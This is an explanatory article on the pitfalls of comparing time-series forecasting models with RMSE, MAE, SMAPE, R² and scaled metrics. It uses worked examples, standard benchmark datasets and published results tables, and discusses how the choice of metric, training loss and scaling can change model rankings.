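# Pitfalls in comparing forecasting models with RMSE, MAE, SMAPE and R² across several datasets

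## What a forecast comparison reports: RMSE, MAE, SMAPE and R²

Time series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity, such as a household's hourly electricity use or the daily price of a currency, from a time series, which is a record of its past values measured at regular intervals. A paper that introduces a new forecasting method usually includes a table that compares its accuracy with that of several older methods on the same data. The most common measures of accuracy are the root mean squared error (RMSE), the mean absolute error (MAE), the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) and the coefficient of determination (R²).

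### Testing a forecast on the past

All four metrics score point forecasts, which predict a single number for each future value rather than a range or a probability distribution. Suppose a canteen opens from Monday to Friday, and on Friday evening its manager forecasts how many lunches it will sell on each day of the coming week. That Friday is the forecast origin, the last moment whose data the forecaster may use. The horizon is the number of time steps ahead being forecast, which is one for Monday and five for the following Friday.

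Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, define a forecast's error as the actual value minus the forecast. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, subtracts the actual value from the forecast instead, so a forecast above the actual value has a positive error. The four metrics are the same under either convention because they all discard the sign.

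Researchers usually test a forecasting model on an existing series, which they split in time order into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the first part, the training data. The second part, the validation data, is used to compare settings such as the learning rate or the length of the look-back window (the stretch of past values that the model receives as input) and to decide when to stop training. Researchers then compute the errors reported in the results table on the last part, the test data.

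A fixed-origin test makes all its forecasts from one origin at the start of the test data. For a single series it yields only one forecast at each horizon, and Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a shift in level can then put a poor model ahead of a more suitable one. A rolling-origin test moves the origin forward and forecasts again each time. The canteen's manager would forecast five days ahead from Friday, then five days ahead from Monday using Monday's count, and so on. At each new origin the forecaster can refit the model or only feed it the latest values. According to Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, forecasters usually refit some classical statistical models, but mostly just feed machine-learning models the new data and retrain them only occasionally.

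Two very simple forecasts serve as yardsticks. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value at every horizon. With y(t) for the value at the origin t and ŷ(t+h) for the forecast h steps later, the formula is

ŷ(t+h) = y(t)

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value one season earlier, so that next Wednesday's forecast is last Wednesday's count. If a season has w steps, and ⌈h/w⌉ is h/w rounded up to a whole number, then

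ŷ(t+h) = y(t + h − w·⌈h/w⌉)

The rounding matters only when the horizon is longer than a season. For hourly data with a daily cycle (w = 24), a forecast 30 hours ahead uses the value from 48 hours before its target, because the value from 24 hours before is not yet known. Neither rule has parameters to fit, but they can still be hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the textbook on demand forecasting, cites work by Morlidge in which half of the forecasts from several businesses did not improve on the naive one. The naive forecast is also the best possible forecast for a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous value plus unpredictable noise.

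### The four metrics, worked on five values

In the formulas below, y is an actual value, ŷ is its forecast, ȳ is the mean of the actual values in the test, n is the number of forecasts, and Σ is the sum over all n forecasts.

MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|

MAE is the average size of the error, in the units of the data (lunches, degrees, kilowatt-hours).

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)² ]

RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. It is also in the units of the data, and the squaring gives large errors more weight than small ones. Many tables show the mean squared error (MSE), which is the same quantity before taking the root, so it is in squared units.

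SMAPE = (1/n) Σ 200·|y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

SMAPE expresses each absolute error as a percentage of the mean of the absolute actual and forecast values, then averages these percentages. It has no units and ranges from 0 to 200%.

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

R² compares a forecast's squared errors with those of a constant forecast at the mean of the actual values. It has no units. A perfect forecast scores 1, the constant forecast scores 0, and a forecast with a larger total squared error than the constant scores below 0. Higher is better for R², while lower is better for RMSE, MAE and SMAPE.

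Suppose the canteen sold 20, 24, 30, 26 and 20 lunches, an average of 24, and a model had forecast 22, 23, 26, 27 and 22.

| Day | Actual | Forecast | Error | Absolute error | Squared error | SMAPE term (%) | Squared deviation from 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 22 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 9.52 | 16 |
| Tuesday | 24 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.26 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 30 | 26 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 14.29 | 36 |
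| Thursday | 26 | 27 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3.77 | 4 |
| Friday | 20 | 22 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 9.52 | 16 |
| Sum | 120 | 120 | 0 | 10 | 26 | 41.36 | 72 |

The errors add up to zero even though every forecast was wrong. All four metrics avoid this cancellation by using absolute or squared errors. MAE is 10/5 = 2 lunches. RMSE is √(26/5) = √5.2, or about 2.28 lunches. SMAPE is 41.36/5, about 8.3%, and R² is 1 − 26/72, about 0.64.

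Suppose the previous week's counts were 18, 22, 25, 27 and 21. Of the two baselines, the seasonal naive forecast repeats those five counts, and the naive forecast repeats the last count, 21, every day.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | SMAPE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.0 | 2.28 | 8.3% | 0.64 |
| Seasonal naive | 2.2 | 2.65 | 9.2% | 0.51 |
| Naive | 3.8 | 4.84 | 15.9% | −0.63 |

These results use a fixed origin. If the manager instead moves the origin forward one day at a time and forecasts only the next day, the same naive rule gives forecasts of 21, 20, 24, 30 and 26 for the same week, and its MAE rises to 4.2.

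### The standard datasets

Papers on long-term forecasting (predicting hundreds of steps ahead) use a small set of public datasets. Each contains several parallel series, called channels. The sizes below come from *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, a survey of small forecasting models by Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026).

| Dataset | What it records | Channels | Interval | Time steps |
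|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Oil temperature and loads of an electricity transformer | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same, at a finer interval | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 |
| Electricity (also ECL) | Electricity consumption of 321 clients | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 |
| Traffic | Road occupancy at 862 sensors | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 |
| Weather | Air temperature, humidity, wind speed and other indicators | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 |
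| Exchange | Currency exchange rates | 8 | 1 trading day | 7,588 |

ETT stands for Electricity Transformer Temperature. Zhou and colleagues collected the data in two Chinese counties and published them with *Informer* (2020), a paper on a forecasting model of the same name. According to *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026), the ETT data run from July 2016 to July 2018, and the Weather data come from a station of the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry in Jena, Germany, and cover 2020. *Informer* has a different Weather dataset, with hourly data from nearly 1,600 places in the United States. All the datasets in the table have a daily cycle except Exchange, which has no stable period. Electricity and Traffic also have a weekly cycle.

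In the common protocol, researchers train on 12 months of ETT, validate on 4 and test on 4, which leaves roughly the last four months of the record unused. They split the other datasets into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They then standardise each channel by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. They compute the errors on this scale, so an MAE of 0.3 means an average miss of 0.3 training standard deviations, whatever the original units.

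The test moves the forecast origin forward one step at a time, and at each origin the model forecasts every step up to the horizon at once. The usual horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. ETTh1 has seven channels and a test set of four 30-day months, or 2,880 hours. A 96-hour window fits into those hours at 2,785 positions, so the score at that horizon averages 2,785 × 96 × 7 errors, or nearly 1.9 million.

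### The results table

Comparison tables usually put models in columns and datasets in rows, often with a separate row for each horizon, and mark the best value in each row in bold. Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce a compact example from the paper by Niu and colleagues that introduced PhaseFormer, a small neural network. The numbers are MSE on standardised data, averaged over the four horizons, and every model uses a look-back window of 720 steps. PatchTST and iTransformer are much larger networks based on the Transformer, the architecture used in today's language models. TimeBase, SparseTSF and FITS are small models like PhaseFormer.

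| Dataset | PatchTST | iTransformer | FITS | SparseTSF | TimeBase | PhaseFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.419 | 0.406 | 0.404 | **0.403** |
| ETTh2 | 0.344 | 0.392 | **0.334** | 0.345 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| ETTm1 | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.359 | 0.362 | 0.356 | **0.346** |
| ETTm2 | 0.251 | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.252 | **0.250** | **0.250** |
| Weather | **0.223** | 0.233 | 0.241 | 0.243 | 0.227 | **0.223** |
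| Electricity | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.167 | **0.160** |
| Traffic | 0.394 | 0.406 | 0.410 | 0.413 | 0.418 | **0.386** |

Niu and colleagues conclude from such a table that PhaseFormer has the best average MSE on six of seven datasets, tying on two of them. Claims like this are the norm. The last row of the table in *Informer* counts wins. Of 50 comparisons on single series (five datasets, five horizons, two metrics), Informer won 32, a variant of it with ordinary attention won 12, DeepAR won 6, and the other five methods won none. *TS-RAG* (2026), which presents a model that retrieves similar sequences to help with each forecast, reports "best or near-best performance" on all six datasets, with the lowest average MSE (0.310) and MAE (0.348).

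Outside the long-term benchmarks, the metrics vary more. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) has a table for the M4 forecasting competition series that reports SMAPE and two other measures and highlights the best and second-best results. *SPaRSe-TIME* (2026) compares five models on a household dataset by MAE, RMSE and R². The new model is best on all three, with an R² of 0.503 against 0.385 for the next-best model. *QuantFlow* (2026) reports R² with MSE and MAE for eight datasets, and R² exceeds 0.9 on every one. MSE and R² add up to exactly 1 in each row, as the formulas imply when the actual values have a variance of 1.

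Anyone who builds a table like these has to settle six things, and each of the tables above settles them in its own way.

- The metric. Some papers print one or two; *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) scores the same forecasts by MSE, RMSE, MAE and SMAPE in turn.
- The scaling: whether the errors stay in the units of the data or refer to standardised values, and which stretch of the data supplies the mean and standard deviation.
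- The baselines, meaning the models that fill the other columns, along with the look-back window and the tuning that each of them gets.
- The datasets, and how many series, horizons and test months they contribute.
- The averaging. Errors from several horizons or datasets can go into one mean, as in *TS-RAG*. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) uses ranks, win rates and Elo ratings (a scoring system from chess) instead. Among its twelve models, the one with the lowest RMSE has a win rate of 1.000 and the runner-up 0.909, for ten of eleven opponents beaten.
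- The test of significance, which estimates whether a difference between models could be due to chance. Hewamalage and colleagues list it as an optional last step of an evaluation. For two competing forecasts they describe the Diebold–Mariano test, which was designed for time series, and for a larger group of models the Friedman test, which works on ranks.

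## RMSE and MAE reward different forecasts

Switching the metric from RMSE to MAE can change how models rank, even if every forecast stays the same. Suppose a shop stocks a spare part with intermittent demand, meaning it sells on some days and not on others. Over ten days, customers buy 0 units on six days and 10 units on the other four, and past sales don't help predict which days will have sales. One model forecasts 0 every day, and another forecasts 4, the average daily demand.

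| Forecast | Errors | MAE | RMSE | SMAPE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 on six days, 10 on four | **4.0** | 6.3 | **80%** | −0.67 |
| Always 4 | −4 on six days, 6 on four | 4.8 | **4.9** | 154% | **0** |

For the forecast of 0, the four errors of 10 units give an MAE of 40/10 = 4.0 and an RMSE of √(400/10) = 6.3. For the forecast of 4, the absolute errors sum to 6 × 4 + 4 × 6 = 48 and the squared errors sum to 6 × 16 + 4 × 36 = 240, so MAE is 4.8 and RMSE is √24 = 4.9. R² uses the same squared errors, so it ranks the two forecasts in the same order as RMSE. The SMAPE of 80% for the forecast of 0 depends on a convention. When demand and forecast are both zero, the formula gives 0/0, which is counted in the table as an error of 0%.

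The zero forecast wins on MAE and SMAPE, but a shop that followed it would never stock the part.

### The mean and the median as targets

Write Y for the uncertain future value and x for the forecast. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E(Y − x)² = Var(Y) + (E(Y) − x)²

The variance of Y does not depend on the forecast x, so the expected squared error is smallest when x equals the mean, E(Y). For the spare part, the expected squared error is 24 + (4 − x)².

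Raising a forecast by a small amount δ increases the absolute error by δ for every outcome below the forecast and reduces it by δ for every outcome above. MAE therefore falls as the forecast moves toward the side with more than half of the outcomes, and it is lowest at the median. For the spare part, each extra unit in the forecast adds 1 to the absolute error on six days and subtracts 1 on four, so MAE is 4 + 0.2x for any forecast x between 0 and 10, and it is lowest at 0.

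If the distribution of outcomes is symmetric, its mean and median are equal, so the same forecast is best for both RMSE and MAE. If the distribution is skewed, the best forecasts usually differ. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) illustrates this with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. Its mean is about 4.5 and its median is about 2.5. Even a forecaster who knows this distribution perfectly would need to forecast the mean to minimize expected RMSE and the median to minimize expected MAE.

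The same reasoning applies when a researcher compares finished models without fitting any. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) points out that a method that beats another on MAE produces forecasts closer to the median, whatever its designers intended. The post adds that a zero forecast will always be among the most accurate by MAE for intermittent demand, but this holds only where at least half of the periods have no sales. If the spare part sold on six days out of ten, the median would rise from 0 to 10.

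A general account of which metric suits which target comes from Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. A metric is consistent for a target, such as the mean, if no other forecast has a lower expected error than the target itself, whatever the distribution of outcomes. With x for the forecast and y for the actual value, a metric is consistent for the mean, under mild conditions, if and only if it has the form

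S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where φ is a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards). Choosing φ(x) = x² gives the squared error. For the median the form is

S(x, y) = (1[x ≥ y] − ½)(g(x) − g(y))

where 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 if the forecast is at or above the actual value and 0 otherwise, and g never decreases. Choosing g(x) = x gives half the absolute error. Many metrics fit each form, but up to a constant factor squared error is the only one consistent for the mean that depends on the forecast error alone. A researcher who wants to score forecasts of the mean by their errors therefore has no real alternative to MSE or its root.

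Gneiting also simulated what happens when the metric and the target do not match. Each day's value is the square of a normally distributed number whose variance changes from day to day, as the volatility of a financial asset does. A "statistician" knows the true variance and forecasts the true mean, while a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has a much lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower MAE (0.96 against 0.97). The statistician does worse on MAE only because of forecasting the mean. Forecasting the median, which is 0.455 times each day's variance, would have given the statistician an MAE of 0.86.

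### Large errors and the bounds between the metrics

Squaring also gives a single large error more weight. Suppose model A is off by 1 on each of 100 forecasts, while model B is off by 0.5 on 99 of them and by 20 on the last. Model A has an MAE and an RMSE of 1, while model B has an MAE of 0.70 and an RMSE of 2.06. The one large error makes up 29% of B's total absolute error and 94% of its total squared error. That weight may be right if the error came from a surge in electricity demand that the grid operator had to meet. If a sensor failed that hour, RMSE ranks B below A only because of a faulty reading.

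An identity in the conference abstract *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* makes the relation exact:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

In the canteen example of the previous section, MAE² is 4, the absolute errors 2, 1, 4, 1 and 2 have a variance of 1.2, and RMSE² is 5.2. Since a variance cannot be negative, MAE can never exceed RMSE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size. There is also an upper limit. The sum of the squared errors is at most the square of the summed absolute errors, because squaring the sum only adds cross terms that are zero or positive. Dividing by n and taking the root gives

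MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n · MAE

RMSE reaches the upper limit when one forecast has all the error and the rest are perfect. This limit rules out very little on the standard benchmarks. One ETTh1 score at the 96-step horizon is computed from nearly 1.9 million errors, so RMSE could in principle be about 1,370 times MAE. The lower bound is more useful for reading a results table. If one model's RMSE is below another model's MAE on the same data, the first model must be better on both metrics.

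### The training loss

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to minimise a training loss, usually the squared error (L2 loss) or the absolute error (L1 loss). L2 loss moves the forecasts towards the mean, and L1 loss moves them towards the median. If two copies of the same network both learned that the spare part sells on four days in ten, the copy trained with L1 loss would forecast 0 and the copy trained with L2 loss would forecast 4. A table that reported only MAE would show a 17% lower error for the L1 copy, although both had learned the same thing.

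Hewamalage and colleagues describe published papers that compare methods by MAE but train the proposed method with L1 loss and all its competitors with L2. They call such comparisons unfair, since part of the new model's lead comes from a loss function that any competitor could also have used.

Two papers give an idea of how large that part can be. *CMamba* (2024), which introduces a forecasting network of that name, uses L1 loss and notes that many earlier models used L2. Its authors also ran the necessary check. They trained CMamba and four rivals (ModernTCN, iTransformer, TimeMixer and PatchTST) with each loss in turn, and switching from L2 to L1 improved the result in 37 of 40 cases. A table that set an L1-trained model beside L2-trained rivals would credit the new architecture with this gain. *Mlinear* (2023) shows the effect on a single linear model, on ETTh1:

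| Horizon | Training loss | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | L2 | 0.430 | 0.436 |
| 192 | L1 | 0.414 | 0.420 |
| 336 | L2 | 0.452 | 0.456 |
| 336 | L1 | 0.435 | 0.432 |

Changing the loss lowered MSE by 0.016 at the shorter horizon. In the comparison by Niu and colleagues in the previous section, four models (PhaseFormer, TimeBase, SparseTSF and FITS) lie between 0.403 and 0.419 on ETTh1, which is also a spread of 0.016. Those figures are averages over four horizons, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable, but the effect of changing the loss is clearly large enough to reorder models this close together.

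L1 training lowered MSE as well as MAE, which the argument about means and medians does not predict. That argument describes the best possible forecast under each metric, but a model that learns from a limited, noisy sample can miss it. CMamba suggests two reasons why a model trained with L2 loss misses it by more. Outliers in the training data can make training unstable, and squared error provides only weak gradients, the signals a network uses to adjust its parameters, when errors are small.

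The effect is older than the current models. *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that linear support vector regression clearly beats linear ridge regression on certain datasets, although the two differ only in their objective function. The paper therefore uses validation data to choose between squared and absolute loss for its own network. This is fair if the baselines get the same choice and are otherwise tuned in the same way.

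### The argument between advocates of RMSE and of MAE

Geoscientists have argued for years over whether RMSE or MAE is better. Willmott and Matsuura argued for MAE in 2005, and Willmott later stressed that it is less sensitive to outliers. Chai and Draxler responded in 2014 that RMSE is optimal when errors are normally distributed, and recommended removing outliers. They did not claim that RMSE is better in general, and they favoured reporting several metrics.

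Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, regards the choice between the two camps as a false one and derives each metric from an assumption about the errors. Suppose the errors e are independent and follow one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a given model, is then

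log L = −n log σ − (n/2) log 2π − Σe² / 2σ²

Only the last term depends on the forecasts, so the model with the smallest sum of squared errors is the most likely one. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal, the formula becomes

log L = −n log 2b − Σ|e| / b

where b measures the spread, and the model with the smallest sum of absolute errors is the most likely. Hodson's example for this case is daily rainfall, whose forecast errors tend towards the Laplace shape. The disagreement goes back two centuries. When Fisher showed in 1920 that squared error is optimal for normal errors, he let Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often worked better in practice, because observations usually include some outliers.

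Normal errors have an RMSE about 1.25 times their MAE, and Laplace errors about 1.41 times, so the ratio of the two metrics is a rough clue to the shape of the errors. For the L1-trained model at horizon 192 in *Mlinear*, the ratio is √0.414 / 0.420, or 1.53. That could come from errors with fatter tails than the Laplace distribution, or from pooling channels or periods of very different difficulty. Hodson accepts that in many interesting problems the errors are neither normal nor Laplacian nor independent. On the long-term benchmarks the errors are far from independent, since consecutive test windows overlap almost entirely.

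Normal and Laplace distributions are both symmetric, so the mean and the median are equal in Hodson's two cases. RMSE and MAE then have the same target and differ only in how reliably they identify the better model from a limited test. When outcomes are skewed, as with demand for the spare part, RMSE targets the mean and MAE the median, and no error statistic can determine which one the shop needs. Rostami-Tabar advises starting with the decision the forecast will serve, working out which target that decision needs, and only then choosing the metric and the training loss.

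### Scoring one forecast on several metrics

Most results tables apply two or more metrics to the same forecasts. Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition, objects to this because each metric has its own best forecast. He recommends producing a separate forecast for each metric, even for the same series and time point, and training each model on the metric used to evaluate it. *Operational Research* (2023), an encyclopaedic survey of that field, repeats the conclusion that scoring one point forecast on multiple measures makes little sense.

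*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) extends the argument to forecasts that have to add up, as when a retailer forecasts each product and also the total. In its example, two products have independent demand with the same skewed distribution, which has a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The means add up to 4, the mean of the total. The medians add up to 3.356, but the median of the total is about 3.672. A forecaster whose forecasts must add up therefore cannot minimize MAE at both levels, and RMSE is the suitable metric.

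Gneiting takes a milder position than Kolassa and considers it sound to use several metrics if all of them are consistent for the same target. Competition organisers should announce the metrics or the target in advance, and let participants submit a separate forecast for each metric if the targets differ.

Hewamalage and colleagues object to Kolassa's rule because an application may need one forecast that does reasonably well on every metric. A planner, for example, usually has to pass a single number to the warehouse. *Forecasting and loss functions*, an article in the International Journal of Forecasting, had already argued that one forecast has too many uses for the training loss to match each of them, and that there was little evidence that matching would change how methods compare. Bermúdez and colleagues trained a statistical model on a mixture of RMSE, MAE and the mean absolute percentage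 error (MAPE) and obtained better forecasts overall, including when they scored the results on only one of the three.

In a large-scale study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), Koutsandreas and colleagues tested whether the ranking of forecasting methods changes with the metric, and whether accuracy suffers when the training loss differs from the metric. They found that differences between metrics were small, especially between metrics of the same type, such as two percentage errors. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, the metrics agreed on the consistently best methods when the sample was large, and a mismatch between loss and metric had an insignificant effect on accuracy.

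These results are compatible with Kolassa's claim, which concerns the best forecast for a given distribution of outcomes and holds for a single skewed series. Koutsandreas and colleagues measured methods' average ranks over many series. Those averages can stay the same while the winners on individual series change, and they don't show how large the gaps between methods are. Metrics may also agree because the methods share a target. If every method forecasts the mean, the more accurate ones will tend to do better on MAE too, even if none of them is close to the median.

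In *QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models, CrossFormer comes first on both MAE and MSE when ranks are averaged over all evaluation instances. The paper concludes that the two metrics give highly correlated rankings, although models in the middle of the table move by up to three places between them. Within single instances, the model with the lowest MAE also has the lowest MSE only 54.4% of the time. A paper that tests on six or seven datasets averages over far fewer cases than a large benchmark, so such reversals are more likely to affect its rankings.

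*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares TimesFM-3, a large pre-trained forecasting model from Google, with classical statistical methods on simulated series from eight processes. On one process, the seasonal naive forecast ranks first by MAPE and TimesFM-3 second. MASE divides MAE by the error of a naive forecast. By that metric, AutoARIMA, a classical method that selects its own settings, ranks first on the same process at every series length from 48 observations upwards. The metrics disagree most on the process that generates intermittent series, as the theory predicts.

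## Scale dependence of RMSE and MAE, and scaled alternatives

RMSE and MAE are scale-dependent. They are in the units of the data, so they grow with the scale of the series. This is not a problem on a single series, but when a researcher averages errors over series of different scales, those with the largest scale dominate the result.

Suppose series A has a level near 10,000 and series B a level near 10, with the same number of forecasts for each.

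| | MAE on A | MAE on B | Pooled MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 500 | 1 | 250.5 |
| Model 2 | 480 | 5 | **242.5** |

Model 2 has the lower pooled MAE because its error is 20 units lower on A and only 4 units higher on B, even though its error on B is five times Model 1's. The order reverses if each error is divided by the error of a naive forecast on the same series, say 600 for A and 2 for B. Model 1 then scores 0.83 and 0.50, an average of 0.67, while Model 2 scores 0.80 and 2.50, an average of 1.65.

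RMSE makes the imbalance worse. If all errors within a series have the same size, A adds 250,000 to model 1's squared error for every 1 that B adds. The result also depends on the units. If both series are in kilograms, converting B to grams raises its errors to 1,000 and 5,000. Model 1 then has the lower pooled MAE, 750 against 2,740, although no forecast has changed.

A few large series distorted the RMSE rankings in the M-competition, an early contest between forecasting methods. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* that Zellner declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield re-examined the data and found that 5 of the 1,001 series largely determined the RMSE rankings.

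Armstrong and Collopy then tested how stable such rankings are. They drew five subsamples of 18 annual series and five of about 20 quarterly series from the competition, ranked 11 to 13 methods on each, and correlated the rankings from different subsamples. The average correlation was 0.20 for RMSE and 0.70 for the share of forecasts that beat a random walk. They estimated that RMSE would need 170 annual series to match the statistical significance that the other measure reached with 18. They didn't test a scaled version of RMSE, so the result doesn't separate the instability caused by differences in scale between series from that caused by squaring the errors.

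The scaled alternatives all divide the errors by some measure of scale. If this denominator is constant within a series, it affects how much the series counts in the average but not which model is better on that series. In the example, model 1 has the better average whenever A's denominator is more than five times B's. The table is based on assumed training-data standard deviations of 2,000 for A and 4 for B.

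| Errors divided by | Denominator for A | Denominator for B | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pooled MAE) | 1 | 1 | 250.5 | **242.5** |
| Average actual value of both series together | 5,005 | 5,005 | 0.050 | **0.048** |
| Average actual value of each series | 10,000 | 10 | **0.075** | 0.274 |
| Training standard deviation of each series | 2,000 | 4 | **0.250** | 0.745 |
| Naive error on each series | 600 | 2 | **0.67** | 1.65 |

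### Standardised errors

In the common protocol for long-term forecasting, which Ait Yahia and colleagues describe, a value y becomes z = (y − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are its channel's training mean and standard deviation. The mean cancels when one subtracts the forecast:

z − ẑ = (y − ŷ)/σ

Standardising a channel divides its MAE by σ, the standard deviation used for scaling, and its MSE by σ². Researchers can then average errors over a transformer's oil temperature and electrical loads, which have different units. *LiveHouse-TS* also computes MSE and RMSE on standardised series, so that datasets of different magnitude count comparably.

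Standardised errors no longer have a physical unit. A standardised MAE of 0.3 on Electricity cannot be converted back into kilowatt-hours, because it is an average over 321 clients, each with its own σ. *Dualformer* (2026), which introduces a forecasting network of that name, calls such results difficult to interpret and also reports errors in the original units. In those units, Dualformer's MAE is 1.37 on ETTm1, 1.60 on ETTh1, 10.85 on Weather and 253.57 on Electricity. Electricity would account for 95% of a plain average of the four.

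Differences in scale also matter within the Electricity dataset. Of the four models compared, iTransformer has the highest MAE there (295.98) but the lowest RMSE (2,761.75). Each model's RMSE is nine to eleven times its MAE, whereas normally distributed errors would give a ratio of about 1.25. A few very large clients probably account for most of the squared error.

Standardising also has a weakness, because σ measures how widely a channel's values spread rather than how hard they are to predict. If a channel rises evenly from 0 to 100 over 1,000 training steps, its σ is about 29, although it rises by only 0.1 per step. A forecast that misses by 10, which is 100 steps of growth, then has a standardised error of only 0.35. Conversely, a channel that is nearly constant in training has a σ close to zero, so any later movement can dominate the average over channels.

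### Dividing by the actual values

A second family of metrics expresses the error as a share of the actual values. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) does this for one series:

WAPE = Σ |y − ŷ| / Σ |y|

The normalised deviation (ND) has the same formula, but its sums run over all the series in a dataset. The normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE) also pools all the series:

NRMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)² ] / [ (1/n) Σ |y| ]

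These metrics add up many actual values before dividing, so a single value near zero does not distort them the way it distorts SMAPE. They are undefined only if every actual value in the sum is zero, which can happen when a part sells rarely and the horizon is short.

ND and NRMSE divide every error in a dataset by the same number. This makes datasets easier to compare, but a large series still has as much weight within its dataset as it does under MAE or RMSE. In the example, model 2 still has the lower ND, at 4.8% against 5.0% for model 1. Averaging a separate WAPE for each series reverses the ranking, with 7.5% for model 1 and 27.4% for model 2.

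Papers don't always make clear which version of WAPE they use. In *Dualformer*'s results for the Weather dataset, iTransformer has a 27% higher MAE than the simple linear model DLinear (15.61 against 12.29) but a lower WAPE (6.75% against 7.29%). If both WAPE figures had the same denominator, they would rank the models as MAE does, so they are presumably averages of separate ratios, one for each channel.

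These metrics also need a meaningful zero. If temperatures average 10 °C and a model's MAE is 2 degrees, its WAPE is 20%. In kelvin, the average is about 283, and the same forecasts have a WAPE of 0.7%.

The denominator can also change for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Suppose a series stays at 10 for ten days and a model misses by 1 each day, which gives a WAPE of 10%. If one of the ten values jumps to 110 and the model still misses by 1 each day, the WAPE falls to 5%. Hewamalage and colleagues describe similar distortions when a series trends or shifts level within the horizon. Dividing by the average of the training data avoids dependence on the test values, but that average may be out of date by the time of the test.

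Like MAE, WAPE and ND favor forecasts of the median. A forecast of zero always has a WAPE of 100%. For the spare part that sells 10 units on four days in ten, a constant forecast of 4 units has a WAPE of 120%, so the useless zero forecast scores better. NRMSE reverses the order, with 1.58 for the zero forecast and 1.22 for the forecast of 4.

### Ratios to a baseline's error

Dividing a model's error by a baseline's error adjusts for both the scale of a series and how hard it is to forecast. Armstrong and Collopy proposed doing this for each forecast separately. If the actual value is 115, a model that forecasts 120 has an error of 5 and a random-walk forecast of 105 has an error of 10, so the ratio is 0.5. If the baseline is exactly right, the ratio is infinite. Armstrong and Collopy therefore replaced ratios above 10 with 10 and ratios below 0.01 with 0.01. In *Another look at measures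 of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler object that such ratios have an undefined mean and infinite variance, so their average may not converge as the number of forecasts grows.

It is safer to average first and divide afterwards. The relative MAE of a model on one series is

RelMAE = MAE of the model / MAE of the baseline

with both errors from the same test period. A value below 1 means that the model beat the baseline there. The calculation needs several forecasts per series, since with only one it is again a single ratio.

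RelMAE also depends on how well the baseline happens to perform. In the canteen example, the model's MAE is 2.0 lunches and the naive forecast's is 3.8, a ratio of 0.53. If the last Friday before the test had been a public holiday with only 5 lunches, the naive forecast would repeat 5 all week and its MAE would be 19. With the same model forecasts, the ratio would fall to 0.11.

### MASE and RMSSE

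Hyndman and Koehler's solution was to take the baseline's error from the training data. With T training values and a season of m steps, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is

MASE = MAE / q, where q = (1/(T − m)) Σ |y(t) − y(t − m)|

and the sum runs over the training values from t = m + 1 to T. Setting m = 1 gives the average one-step error of the naive forecast, and setting m to the length of a season gives that of the seasonal naive forecast. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which the M5 forecasting competition used, does the same with squared errors:

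RMSSE = √[ MSE / ((1/(T − m)) Σ (y(t) − y(t − m))²) ]

In the week before the test, the canteen's count changed by 4, 3, 2 and 6 lunches from day to day, so with m = 1, q is the mean of these changes, 3.75. The model's MASE is 2.0/3.75 = 0.53 and its RMSSE is √(5.2/16.25) = 0.57.

Hyndman and Koehler proposed scaled errors as the standard measure of forecast accuracy. They supported the proposal with three ordinary series, which were one from the M3 forecasting competition, the monthly returns of Disney stock, and the monthly sales of a lubricant. These series contain zeros, negative values or runs of equal values, and among the scale-free measures in their comparison only MASE gave usable results on all three. MASE can also compare methods from a single forecast per series, which RelMAE cannot do reliably. Franses (2015) supports the proposal in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*,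 arguing that MASE fits the Diebold–Mariano test of equal accuracy, while various other criteria lack the statistical properties that the test requires.

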